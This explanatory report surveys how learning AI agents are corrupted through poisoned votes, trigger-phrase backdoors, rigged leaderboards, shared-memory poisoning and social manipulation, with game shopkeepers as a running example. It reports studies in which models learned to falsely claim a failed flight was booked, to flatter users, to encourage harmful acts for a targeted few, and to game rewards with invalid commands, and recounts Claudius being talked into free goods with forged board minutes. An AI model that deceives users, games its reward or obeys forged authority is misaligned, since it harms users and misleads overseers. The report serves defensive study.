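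The claim that Optimus tolerates a filter that misses 85% of one type of abuse held for only two of the three types tested, biased opinions and replies that ignored signs of distress. For the most common type, in which the chatbot agrees with someone's hateful remark, the toxic rate was still 46%, and it was 28.3% even when the filter caught 45% of such examples.

The full process also has drawbacks. For 22,000 examples, it took about four hours of computing instead of one and a quarter, and the chatbot became somewhat worse at predicting how people really talk. Its perplexity, roughly the number of word fragments that were plausible at each step, rose from 4.27 to 6.22. A company could easily accept both drawbacks in return for a chatbot that doesn't abuse people.

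The filter is harder to use in a fantasy game. It wrongly flagged only about 2% of the harmless examples, but the harmless examples came from everyday small talk. Players who threaten to stab each other in character would probably set it off much more often, and each false alarm would replace a line that suits a pirate character with an apology. A studio would need to test the filter on its own players' dialogue first. Like voice moderation, Optimus does nothing about polite lies such as the one about forged coins.

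### Copying how people play

Agents can imitate actions the same way they imitate words, with the situation in the game as the context c and the player's next move as y. The hours of play that bot farms add to a game's logs could do the most direct harm when agents imitate actions.

Microsoft's Forza racing games have computer-controlled drivers called Drivatars that learn from how people drive. The first Forza Motorsport introduced them in 2005, and since Forza Motorsport 5 in 2013 a player's Drivatar has been able to race against other people while the player is away. Griefers in racing games mostly ram other cars. A driver who rams on purpose and a beginner who brakes too late produce similar driving data, and an agent that copies either will hit other cars.

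Tying each Drivatar to one player makes moderation easier. If a Drivatar drives dangerously, the studio knows whose driving to check, and if each player has a separate model, it can reset that one without retraining the rest. A single model trained on everyone's driving would show a weaker form of the habit in every race, and the source would be harder to trace. The studio could also limit how hard any computer-controlled car can hit another, whatever it has learned.

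Lenta.ru's *Activision запатентовала ИИ для реплик NPC* (2026) reports on an Activision patent application, published on 12 November 2026, for a similar system that works with speech. It would analyze players' spoken reactions and train computer-controlled allies and enemies to copy their manner and taunts. According to an Activision filing quoted by eXputer, the system would pair each reaction with the game event that triggered it, and a neural network would learn to produce reactions to similar events.

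Activision has not confirmed that it will use this idea in any game, and companies often patent ideas they never build (Mercer, 2026, *Activision Patent Trains NPC Trash Talk on Player Voice Chat*). The application also names the outside voice services Discord and TeamSpeak as possible sources of recordings. The press coverage doesn't explain how players would consent, which is the issue that got Lee Luda's makers into trouble.

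According to Z0RN (2026), in *Activision Blizzard*, filters would remove insults and problematic language from the recordings. This is more delicate than ordinary moderation, where a chat filter can delete a borderline taunt with little harm. Here the company wants the taunts, so the filter would have to keep the hostility that players enjoy and remove the kind that drives them away. Players disagree about where that line is, and reworded abuse in the chatbot experiments got through filters that had a much simpler task.

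Bots that taunt players might also make those players more toxic. Toxic behaviour spreads between people within a Call of Duty match, and if a bot's taunts have the same effect, the system would record reactions its own bots had provoked and train the next version on them.

A studio could build these bots more safely by using a vetted list, as LIGHT does. Actors could record a few thousand approved taunts, and the bots could learn from players' reactions only when to use each one. The bots would use less slang, but players could not teach them new words.

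## Agents that learn from users' ratings and reactions

When an agent trains on ratings and reactions, people's responses to a reply make similar replies more or less likely in future. The agent doesn't copy what people write, so a troll has to get it to produce a bad reply and then reward that reply. In laboratory tests, a few hundred false votes changed a model's preferences. In the real services whose makers have explained what went wrong, however, the trouble came from rewards that measured the wrong thing, and none of the makers blamed trolls.

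### From a reaction to a change in weights

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified example. Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average:

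**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so a model trained to earn more reward will show the first and hold back the second. Each reaction changes the weights θ roughly like this:

**change in θ ∝ reward × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)**

Here s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that suggestion more likely. A positive reward moves them that way, and a negative one does the opposite. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

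Chatbots more often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One preference-tuning method for such votes, called KTO, adjusts the weights to make this number as small as possible on average:

**L = 1 − σ( f β [ r − z ] ), where r = log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]**

- x is the conversation and y is the reply that the user rated.
- f is the vote, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r measures how much likelier the reply has become than it was in π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before training. It starts at 0.
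- z is the average of r over the replies the model would now give, so a praised reply has to gain more than replies in general.
- β sets how strongly a given change in probability affects the result.
- σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, as in the Optimus formula.

Before training, L is 0.5. With β at 0.1 and z still about 0, L falls to 0.483 if the model becomes twice as likely to give a praised reply. Halving the probability of a reply with a thumbs-down lowers L by the same amount. The formula has no term for whether the reply was true or who voted.

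Users can upvote only replies that the model gives, and an upvote teaches the model little if it already gives that reply almost every time. To plant a reply, an attacker therefore needs prompts that produce it some of the time.

### Planting falsehoods with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could do this. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to state a chosen falsehood. The attacker then upvoted the falsehood and downvoted the correct answer. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary ratings from a public dataset and used KTO to train Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the combined data. Most tests used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

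The first experiment measured how much false information preference tuning could plant in a case made easier for the attacker, who could write directly into the training data and pair a plain question with the false answer. The model then chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Ordinary users don't have that access, so these figures are an upper bound.

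With only prompts and votes, the attack did much less, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | Model went back to its usual answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Model went back to its usual answers |
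| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The last column is closer to real use, because people rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from. In that column, the attacker failed to plant false facts even when the researchers raised the dataset to 5,000 examples and the attacker's share to 40%. With 10,000 examples, half of them the attacker's, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but an attacker who supplies half of all ratings already more or less controls the service.

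The code result is more worrying. The attacker trained the model to leave out the check that a program has connected to the intended server, and without that check a third party may be able to read or alter the traffic. The program still runs, so a user may not notice. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack worked better than the one with the invented animal because the model could already write such code and the votes only had to make it more common, whereas the invented animal required overriding what the model had already learned. By the same reasoning, trolls could probably teach the invented shopkeeper to be rude more easily than they could teach it that a rival guild forges coins.

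The attack was also much weaker under direct preference optimization (DPO), the kind of preference tuning that Optimus uses in its last step. The figures were 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below the 65% under KTO. The result shows that the weakness isn't confined to one formula, but it also suggests that the choice of formula may matter a good deal.

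Several features of the experiment make a real attack look easier than it would be. One user supplied a tenth of the data, the researchers didn't filter out strange prompts or repeated votes, and the ordinary ratings covered other subjects, so no honest user voted against the falsehood. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check that their prompts could draw out the false statement, which happened 43% of the time. They didn't train it, so the study doesn't show that votes can poison a model of that size.

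However, a single account could cast 200 votes in ten days at the rate of 20 ratings a day assumed earlier for fake accounts. A general test would also not have revealed the damage, because the model's score on a short exam covering many subjects fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% in the direct-access test.

### Why honest votes may not dilute a narrow attack

In a test by Hillel and colleagues using the financial news, the number of false votes mattered more than their share. They mixed 100 of the attacker's examples, about 1% of the total, with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without any poisoned data. This weakens companies' reason to hope that millions of honest ratings will drown out a few hundred false ones.

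A larger study of other training data found the same pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. A hundred such documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

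They also fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly when they trained it through OpenAI's public service.

The likely reason is that most clean examples have nothing to do with the subject of the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that false votes all push the weights in one direction, while honest votes on other subjects push in unrelated directions and cancel little of it. A rough way to see this is to count only the votes on one subject:

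**local share = false votes on the subject / all votes on the subject**

Subjects that few people ask about are the easiest to corrupt with false ratings, and complaints from other users are least likely to reveal the damage there. Suppose an AI shopkeeper in a game receives 10,000 honest ratings, and an attacker adds 100 false ones about an obscure guild. The false ratings are only about 1% of the total, but if just 20 of the honest ratings concern that guild, they are 83% of what the model learns from about it. If the attacker had instead tried to make the shopkeeper rude to everyone, all 10,000 honest ratings would have counted against him.

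This is a simplification, because a model also applies what it learns on one subject to others. Souly and colleagues also gave their attacker more power than a voter has, since he wrote the poisoned examples himself. They used models much smaller than the leading ones and didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives the safety training that normally follows. They found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar attack, though the speed varied from one experiment to another. An agent that keeps learning from honest users might lose a planted behaviour in the same way once the attacker stops voting.

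### Rigged votes on public rankings

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a public ranking, and a high place is valuable advertising. The site fits a score to each model so that, as nearly as possible:

**probability that model a beats model b = σ(score of a − score of b)**

Developers often train reward models with the same formula that the ranking uses, so attacks on the ranking are a useful test of how well this way of counting votes resists cheating.

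The obvious way to cheat is to vote for one model whenever it appears. In simulations, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving a model from 129th place to 128th took 126 such votes, and moving it up 50 places took 1,246. But Chatbot Arena has more than 190 models, so any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated that an attacker would have to go through more than 10,000 comparisons to move a model up a single place.

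They also found a much more efficient attack. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change a third model's score. For example, if false votes raise the score of a model that the favoured one has often beaten, those old wins count for more. The attacker needs to recognize the anonymous models from their answers, which a trained classifier could usually do.

Min and colleagues simulated this using about 1.7 million real votes, to avoid disturbing the site. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places, compared with four for the obvious method. They report that even a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. The false votes made up just over 1% of the total, since the ranking already included about 1.5 million honest votes. Many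 models have nearly equal scores, so a small increase is enough to pass several of them.

The defences worked best against simple attacks. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest method. A statistical test for unusual voters caught some of the better attacks, but when the attacker cast about a fifth of his votes normally, it caught only 20% and he lost less than 15% of his gain. Discarding votes that contradicted the existing scores still let him raise a model six or seven places, and it would also slow the rise of a model that had really improved. Rigging a ranking does not change any model's weights, but it can harm a learning agent if its developer trains on the votes or uses the ranking to choose which version to release.

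### Flattery without hostile users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

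According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A model's total reward is a weighted sum of several signals:

**R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …**

Adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on users' votes. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the votes have a weight of 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.06. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it loses by 0.08. OpenAI believes that something like this happened with GPT‑4o, and that its main signal had been holding flattery in check. The company made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and recent data, so the votes may not have been the only cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said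 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. The update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and followed the users' judgement. It has since said that it will hold back a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the numbers look good.

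Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the same trade-off more cleanly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and released them to randomly chosen users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users |
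|---|---|
| 0 | Starting point |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Scores for helpfulness and safety fell as hearts rose, and the last version had the larger loss of helpfulness. The tone became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart when they end a conversation happily, so the model learned an easy way to imitate such endings. Nobody had attacked the system and users rated sincerely, but hearts measured something narrower than the quality of the reply.

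Another Meta team relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from the preferences of trained, paid annotators, because reactions from the public remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The researchers used only two of the reactions they tried, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, to help choose which replies to train on. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long controlled tests, the best by 19.4% on a measure of how deeply people engaged. The results show that a company can learn from live conversations without making users' reactions the main reward, but they don't prove that the characters were good for people, since flattery can also raise engagement.

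### When a model learns whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on votes can also produce bad behaviour that only a few users see, which is harder to notice than flattery that reaches everyone. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 over repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users.

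In one setting, a user asked for a flight booking and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to say it had booked the flight. In another, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When they rewarded encouragement, the model began to encourage them, although its earlier safety training should have prevented this.

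The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from what they had said about themselves and encouraged their worst ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This is the same effect as the narrow attack, although nobody was attacking the model. The other users' votes came from conversations that looked different, so they hardly affected what the model learned to say to the 2%.

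Standard tests for flattery and abuse often showed no change in these models. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harm but improved the test scores, which could make a developer overconfident. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about the flight and began talking people out of the trip instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

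Language models played all the users, and the researchers deliberately made some of these users easy to exploit, so the study can't show how often this happens to real people. The researchers name sabotage as a possible source of bad votes but didn't simulate it. If a group of trolls rewarded abuse, the same process might produce an agent that is abusive mainly to people who write like the trolls. Fewer people would then encounter the abuse, but tests on ordinary messages could easily miss it.

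### Cursor's live training

Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on what programmers do after it has changed their code. Each round of the cycle described earlier takes about five hours and uses billions of word fragments from interactions with the current version. The speed matters for quality because programmers are then reacting to the model being trained, not to an older one that made different mistakes.

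Jackson and colleagues report these changes from controlled tests on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, but they come from people at work, so they are better evidence than gains from a test with simulated users. Keeping an edit also sets a higher bar than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes. This doesn't apply to a troll, who can keep bad code in a project he never intends to use.

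During training, Cursor's model Composer twice learned to earn reward without doing better work. Composer has to issue commands to read files and run programs. In one case, Cursor at first discarded any example containing an invalid command, so the model received no penalty for a failed task if it had issued one. The model learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

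The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour was often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions help when a request is unclear, but the reward set no limit on them, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

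The broken commands illustrate a risk of dealing with trolls by discarding their messages. A developer who drops every conversation in which the user swore also drops the failures that made sincere users swear. Those failures then no longer count against the model, so it gets less training to avoid them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. Each trick then works like a bug report. This is persuasive for the two cases they describe, but it assumes that users want the agent to work, and they don't discuss users who want it to fail. Their training needs large batches to make progress, so one such user would have little effect on Composer's general behaviour. However, the results on narrow attacks suggest that such a user might have more effect on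 code that few others write.

### Learning from a handful of conversations

At the other extreme, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, update a model after very little use. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, and the new system trains the model behind it while they work:

1. The user replies to something the agent did, perhaps with thanks, a repeated request or a correction.
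2. A second model, the judge, reads the action and the reply several times, votes +1, 0 or −1 each time, and takes the majority as the reward.
3. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also boils it down to a short hint. The system compares how likely the agent's words are with and without the hint, and trains the agent towards the version with it.
4. After every 16 samples, the system makes a training step. The agent continues to answer in the meantime.

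In the main experiment, language models played three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each had a preference that they didn't state at the start, such as warm comments or detailed grading. When one model served all three, it took an average of 10.3 sessions before its first replies reliably suited them. With a separate model for each user, the average was 15.0 sessions. Two systems that saved notes without changing the model's weights took between 14.5 and 15.1.

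Changing a private agent's weights was no faster than keeping notes. Wang and colleagues point out that notes take up room in the context every time the agent runs. But an owner can read a bad note and delete it, which is a good reason to prefer notes wherever strangers can reach the agent.

Sharing a model among users made training faster, but it would also spread a troll's influence. The researchers tested only cooperative users, so nobody knows how many sessions a hostile user would need to corrupt the model. Each training step uses 16 samples, so someone who supplied eight would control half of that step's data. The same eight samples would have little effect in Cursor's larger batches. The judge offers some protection if it can recognize false complaints, but it is designed to identify how the user reacted, and a calm false correction looks the same as a true one. The system also limits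 how much a hint can affect any single word fragment. Wang and colleagues added this limit to keep training stable, but it might also weaken the effect of an absurd correction.

### What companies report about hostile ratings

Published accounts of live systems contain very little about users who deliberately vote dishonestly. Han and colleagues go furthest, describing users' feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but they don't give a rate. Their reward model tended to give low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom give a refusal a heart. The researchers tried removing unsafe examples with a simple classifier, saw little improvement, and left hostile examples in the data, relying on a separate safety reward to counteract them. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts, although annoyed but sincere users alone could have caused that.

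A few false reactions could have a disproportionate effect on training because of how the researchers built the data. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of such messages to 10% in a set of a million examples. At the original rate, those 100,000 positive examples would come from roughly 100 million messages. If trolls had left 1,000 false hearts among those messages, they would have affected 0.001% of the messages but supplied 1% of the positive examples.

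Nie and colleagues let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations they select. They introduced this limit so that the model would learn from a variety of characters, but it would also stop a crowd of attackers gathered around one character from dominating the data. It wouldn't stop the same crowd from spreading out over many characters.

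## Agents that remember users, read public posts and meet other agents

When an agent with frozen weights learns by keeping notes, the damage from a false note planted by a hostile user depends mostly on whose conversations the note appears in.

### How a frozen agent learns

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, divide the process into three operations. In simplified form:

- **new store = W(old store, conversation)**
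- **notes shown = R(store, user, request)**
- **reply = f(request, notes shown)**

W writes notes, R retrieves them, and f is the frozen model.

In the memory system that Tablan and colleagues built, the agent writes one rule after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that". It also writes the question a later agent would probably ask when it needed the rule. Later agents search the saved rules as they work. The system ranks the rules by relevance and by a trust score, which depends partly on whether earlier agents found the rule useful.

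In July 2026 they published a test of this system on 97 simulated banking tasks. Each agent attempted every task four times. The agent without memory could search about 700 bank policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next.

| Model | No memory | Notes, told only whether it succeeded | Notes, also shown the right steps after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
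| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

With notes and corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. The improvement began with the second attempt. Lessons from other tasks hardly helped on a first attempt, so most of the gain came from meeting the same situation again.

The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. Their feedback was always correct because a program compared the bank's database with the right answer. They acknowledge that feedback in real use comes late, wrong or not at all. One of their rules could make wrong feedback more harmful. The agent must never contradict or weaken a note marked as verified. This protects good notes from later mistakes, but it would also protect a hostile user's false "correction" if that were marked as verified.

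### How one user's note misleads another

The lie about forged coins from the first section would reach an innocent player like this:

1. A troll tells the shopkeeper the lie, and W saves it in a store that serves all players.
2. The next day a member of the guild he accused asks to buy a sword. R searches the store for anything about her guild and finds the note.
3. The note enters the context next to her request, and the model refuses the sale.

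She sees only a rude shopkeeper. Nothing in her own conversation explains the refusal, so she can't correct the mistake or usefully report it.

A rough estimate of the number of players affected is:

**expected victims = s × N × r × a**

Here s is the chance that the system saves the lie, N is the number of later customers, r is the chance that the system retrieves the note for any one of them, and a is the chance that the model acts on it. With invented values of 0.5, 1,000, 0.1 and 0.6, the troll's one message would affect 30 people on average. If R can search only the notes from a customer's own conversations, r is zero for everyone except the troll, so the lie affects no other customers.

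Yang and colleagues measured something close to r × a with sincere users. In their main example, a hospital employee asks for last year's patients and explains that she means the past 12 months, and the agent saves this definition. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent counts two patients instead of none. The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired them with related requests from other users. GPT-4o, which ran the agents, answered all of these requests correctly when the conventions weren't in its memory.

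| Shared memory | Later answers that changed | After cleaning the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose conventions that would cause trouble and requests those conventions would affect, so they don't measure how often colleagues mislead one another in an ordinary office. The tests do show that a frozen model often applies a stranger's note without checking whether it fits, and many of the errors were hard to notice. In the eICU tests, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, while in the MIMIC-III tests, 41% were failures to answer.

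The cleaning step used a language model to remove personal conventions from each record before saving it. It worked well on Slack, where the memory contained only conversation. The hospital agent also saved the programs it had written, so a convention could remain in the code after the cleaning step had removed it from the text.

A game character's memory is more like the Slack case, but the 6% figure probably would not apply to a troll, because the cleaner removes preferences and working habits but keeps factual content. A troll's claim that "that guild pays in forged coins" is phrased as a fact, so the cleaner might well keep it.

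Studies of deliberate attacks also report high success rates, though mostly under favourable conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier paper in which an attack placed a false record in memory more than 95% of the time and changed later behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets. It notes that those tests largely used idealized or controlled settings. The attack also got past moderation filters because the planted text looked plausible and harmless. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich found large differences between the five memory systems they tested on 155 long tasks, so results for one system do not reliably predict results for another.

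### What separate memory protects

According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each saved memory to one account and never show it to another. Mem0, a memory system that developers build into their own agents, stores all users' notes in one database and filters each search by user. This gives the same protection as long as the software applies the filter to every search.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with simulated users in which searches of a shared memory store returned other people's entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering searches by owner, or checking the owner of each result could each prevent this. The tests covered leaks of private information, not planted lies, but both depend on the agent retrieving an entry that came from someone else.

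An agent that keeps each customer's notes strictly private can't use what it learned from one customer to help the next. In the banking tests, those notes would have helped only when the same customer returned with the same problem. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise called ShareMem, which shares experience of how to do tasks but keeps each person's preferences separate. This should help with privacy more than with lies, because a false claim about forged coins looks like knowledge of the world, which such a system might share.

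For a game, a safer compromise is to share only what the game's own records confirm. The server records which coins are genuine, so the shopkeeper never needs to take a player's word for it. The shopkeeper can keep gossip that the server can't check in its notes for the player who told it.

Private memory also doesn't protect a user from text that his assistant reads for him. In 60 days of checking links in email, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 real businesses to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. Many of the companies hid these notes behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. A successful attempt would have led the assistant to favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft didn't count how many attempts succeeded, and says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Only the person who clicked would get the biased advice, but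 a company can put the same button in front of thousands of people.

A false note about a user can also become harder to correct. The survey describes simulations in which agents repeated or assumed what they had stored about a person, and the person's replies then reinforced the stored profile. Most assistants let users delete such an entry, but the guild member in the example above can't, because the note about her guild is in the shopkeeper's memory rather than hers.

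### Adapting the weights during a session

Systems that train during a session usually leave the main weights alone and adjust a small add-on called an adapter.

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning*, found that learning from hostile queries raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points across four models. Screening incoming queries flagged every attack. They also tried a perplexity-based detector on one model, where it flagged none of the successful attacks.

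A developer who wants this kind of learning should therefore check each message before the adapter trains on it. Discarding the adapter when the session ends is enough to protect other users in a private chat. But a game session might include every player in a tavern, and they would all be talking to the altered character until it reset.

Training on hostile messages can also make an agent harder to manipulate, if something other than the hostile user decides what counts as a good reply. Fallah and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by having Qwen3-8B follow several complicated rules while a second model, playing a hostile user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Before this training, the attacker cut the share of conversations in which Qwen3-8B followed its rules from 54.3% to 27.2%.

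| Method | Later scenarios, not yet trained on | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Not reported | 27.2% |
| Past examples placed in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, best of three training methods | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had practised on, so the 61.2% is a better guide to how it would handle a new troll. The other two training methods finished at 49.0% and 43.9%. Past examples didn't help at all, although replaying earlier attempts had nearly doubled the success rate in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be that old examples go out of date when an attacker adapts, whereas a code repository doesn't adapt to counter the agent.

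An automatic verifier supplied the rewards by checking whether the model had followed the rules. The attacker could write anything but did not set the score. An agent that took its rewards from the people attacking it would face the same problem as the models trained on false votes in the last section. The scores measure only rule-keeping, so they don't show whether the trained model remained as useful to polite users. The result suggests that a game studio could train its characters against simulated trolls and grade them by its own rules.

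### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let versions of its Claude models run real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first, a small fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. It had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

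The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused requests for dangerous material, but customers easily talked it into discounts. It handed out many discount codes, gave away goods including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

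Forgetting was as much of a problem here as learning bad lessons. An agent that doesn't reliably keep what it learns is harder to poison, but it also loses the good advice that would have protected it. Claudius's notes could also be wrong when no customer had misled it. After an episode in which Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

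The second phase used the newer Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. According to Anthropic's second report on the project (December 2025), the shop largely stopped having money-losing weeks. The company thinks forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and it could always see what it had paid for an item.

Adding a second agent as its boss helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the boss approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. The customers, who were employees, also got tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

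They then tried other tricks. One employee claimed, with no evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted on a name for the boss. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a human colleague was the shop's new chief executive, and the project's staff had to step in.

Anthropic then let people outside the company use the shop. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, in an account republished by To Vima, describes three weeks in which nearly 70 of the newspaper's journalists could talk to Claudius. The first version of Claudius was strict while only a handful of them were in the chat. After the rest joined, one reporter persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day on which everything was free. Another invented a company rule and told it to stop charging, and all the prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought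 a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt.

The newer version, with its AI boss, held out for a while. Then the first reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the boss's powers. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

This was more than a jailbreak by the two questions from the first section. The zero prices stayed after the person who had asked for them stopped typing, and every customer got them, even though no weights changed. Everyone shared one shop and one Slack channel, so one journalist's false claim was enough to change the prices for everyone.

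Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with instructions and conversations. The models were well behind current ones, had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic sells, and faced people whom Anthropic had invited to break them. The experiment was therefore a fair test for an online game, where many players would try the same things for fun, but its losses don't predict how an ordinary shop would do. The fixed minimum price suggested earlier for the invented shopkeeper would have blocked the free-for-all, whatever Claudius believed about its board.

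### Posts written for other agents

Agents that read public posts, as Grok does on X, can all find the same post, so separate memory doesn't protect them. If an agent also takes notes, a claim from the post can stay in those notes after the post is gone.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, the software described in the last section, so they may have access to their owners' files and accounts while they read what strangers' agents have written.

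Posts on Moltbook are weak evidence of how agents behave when left alone, because an owner can tell an agent what to write and a person can pose as an agent. A dramatic post about machines rebelling may be a human joke. Posting times help somewhat. An agent that checks the site on a timer posts at regular intervals, and a person giving it orders tends to break the pattern. But a simple script can also post regularly, so a steady rhythm shows that the account is automated, not that a language model chose the words.

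Whether a person or a model wrote a post matters less for security, because a false claim or hidden instruction enters the reading agent's context the same way in either case. An owner who lets an agent use such a site should give it as little access as possible to anything else.

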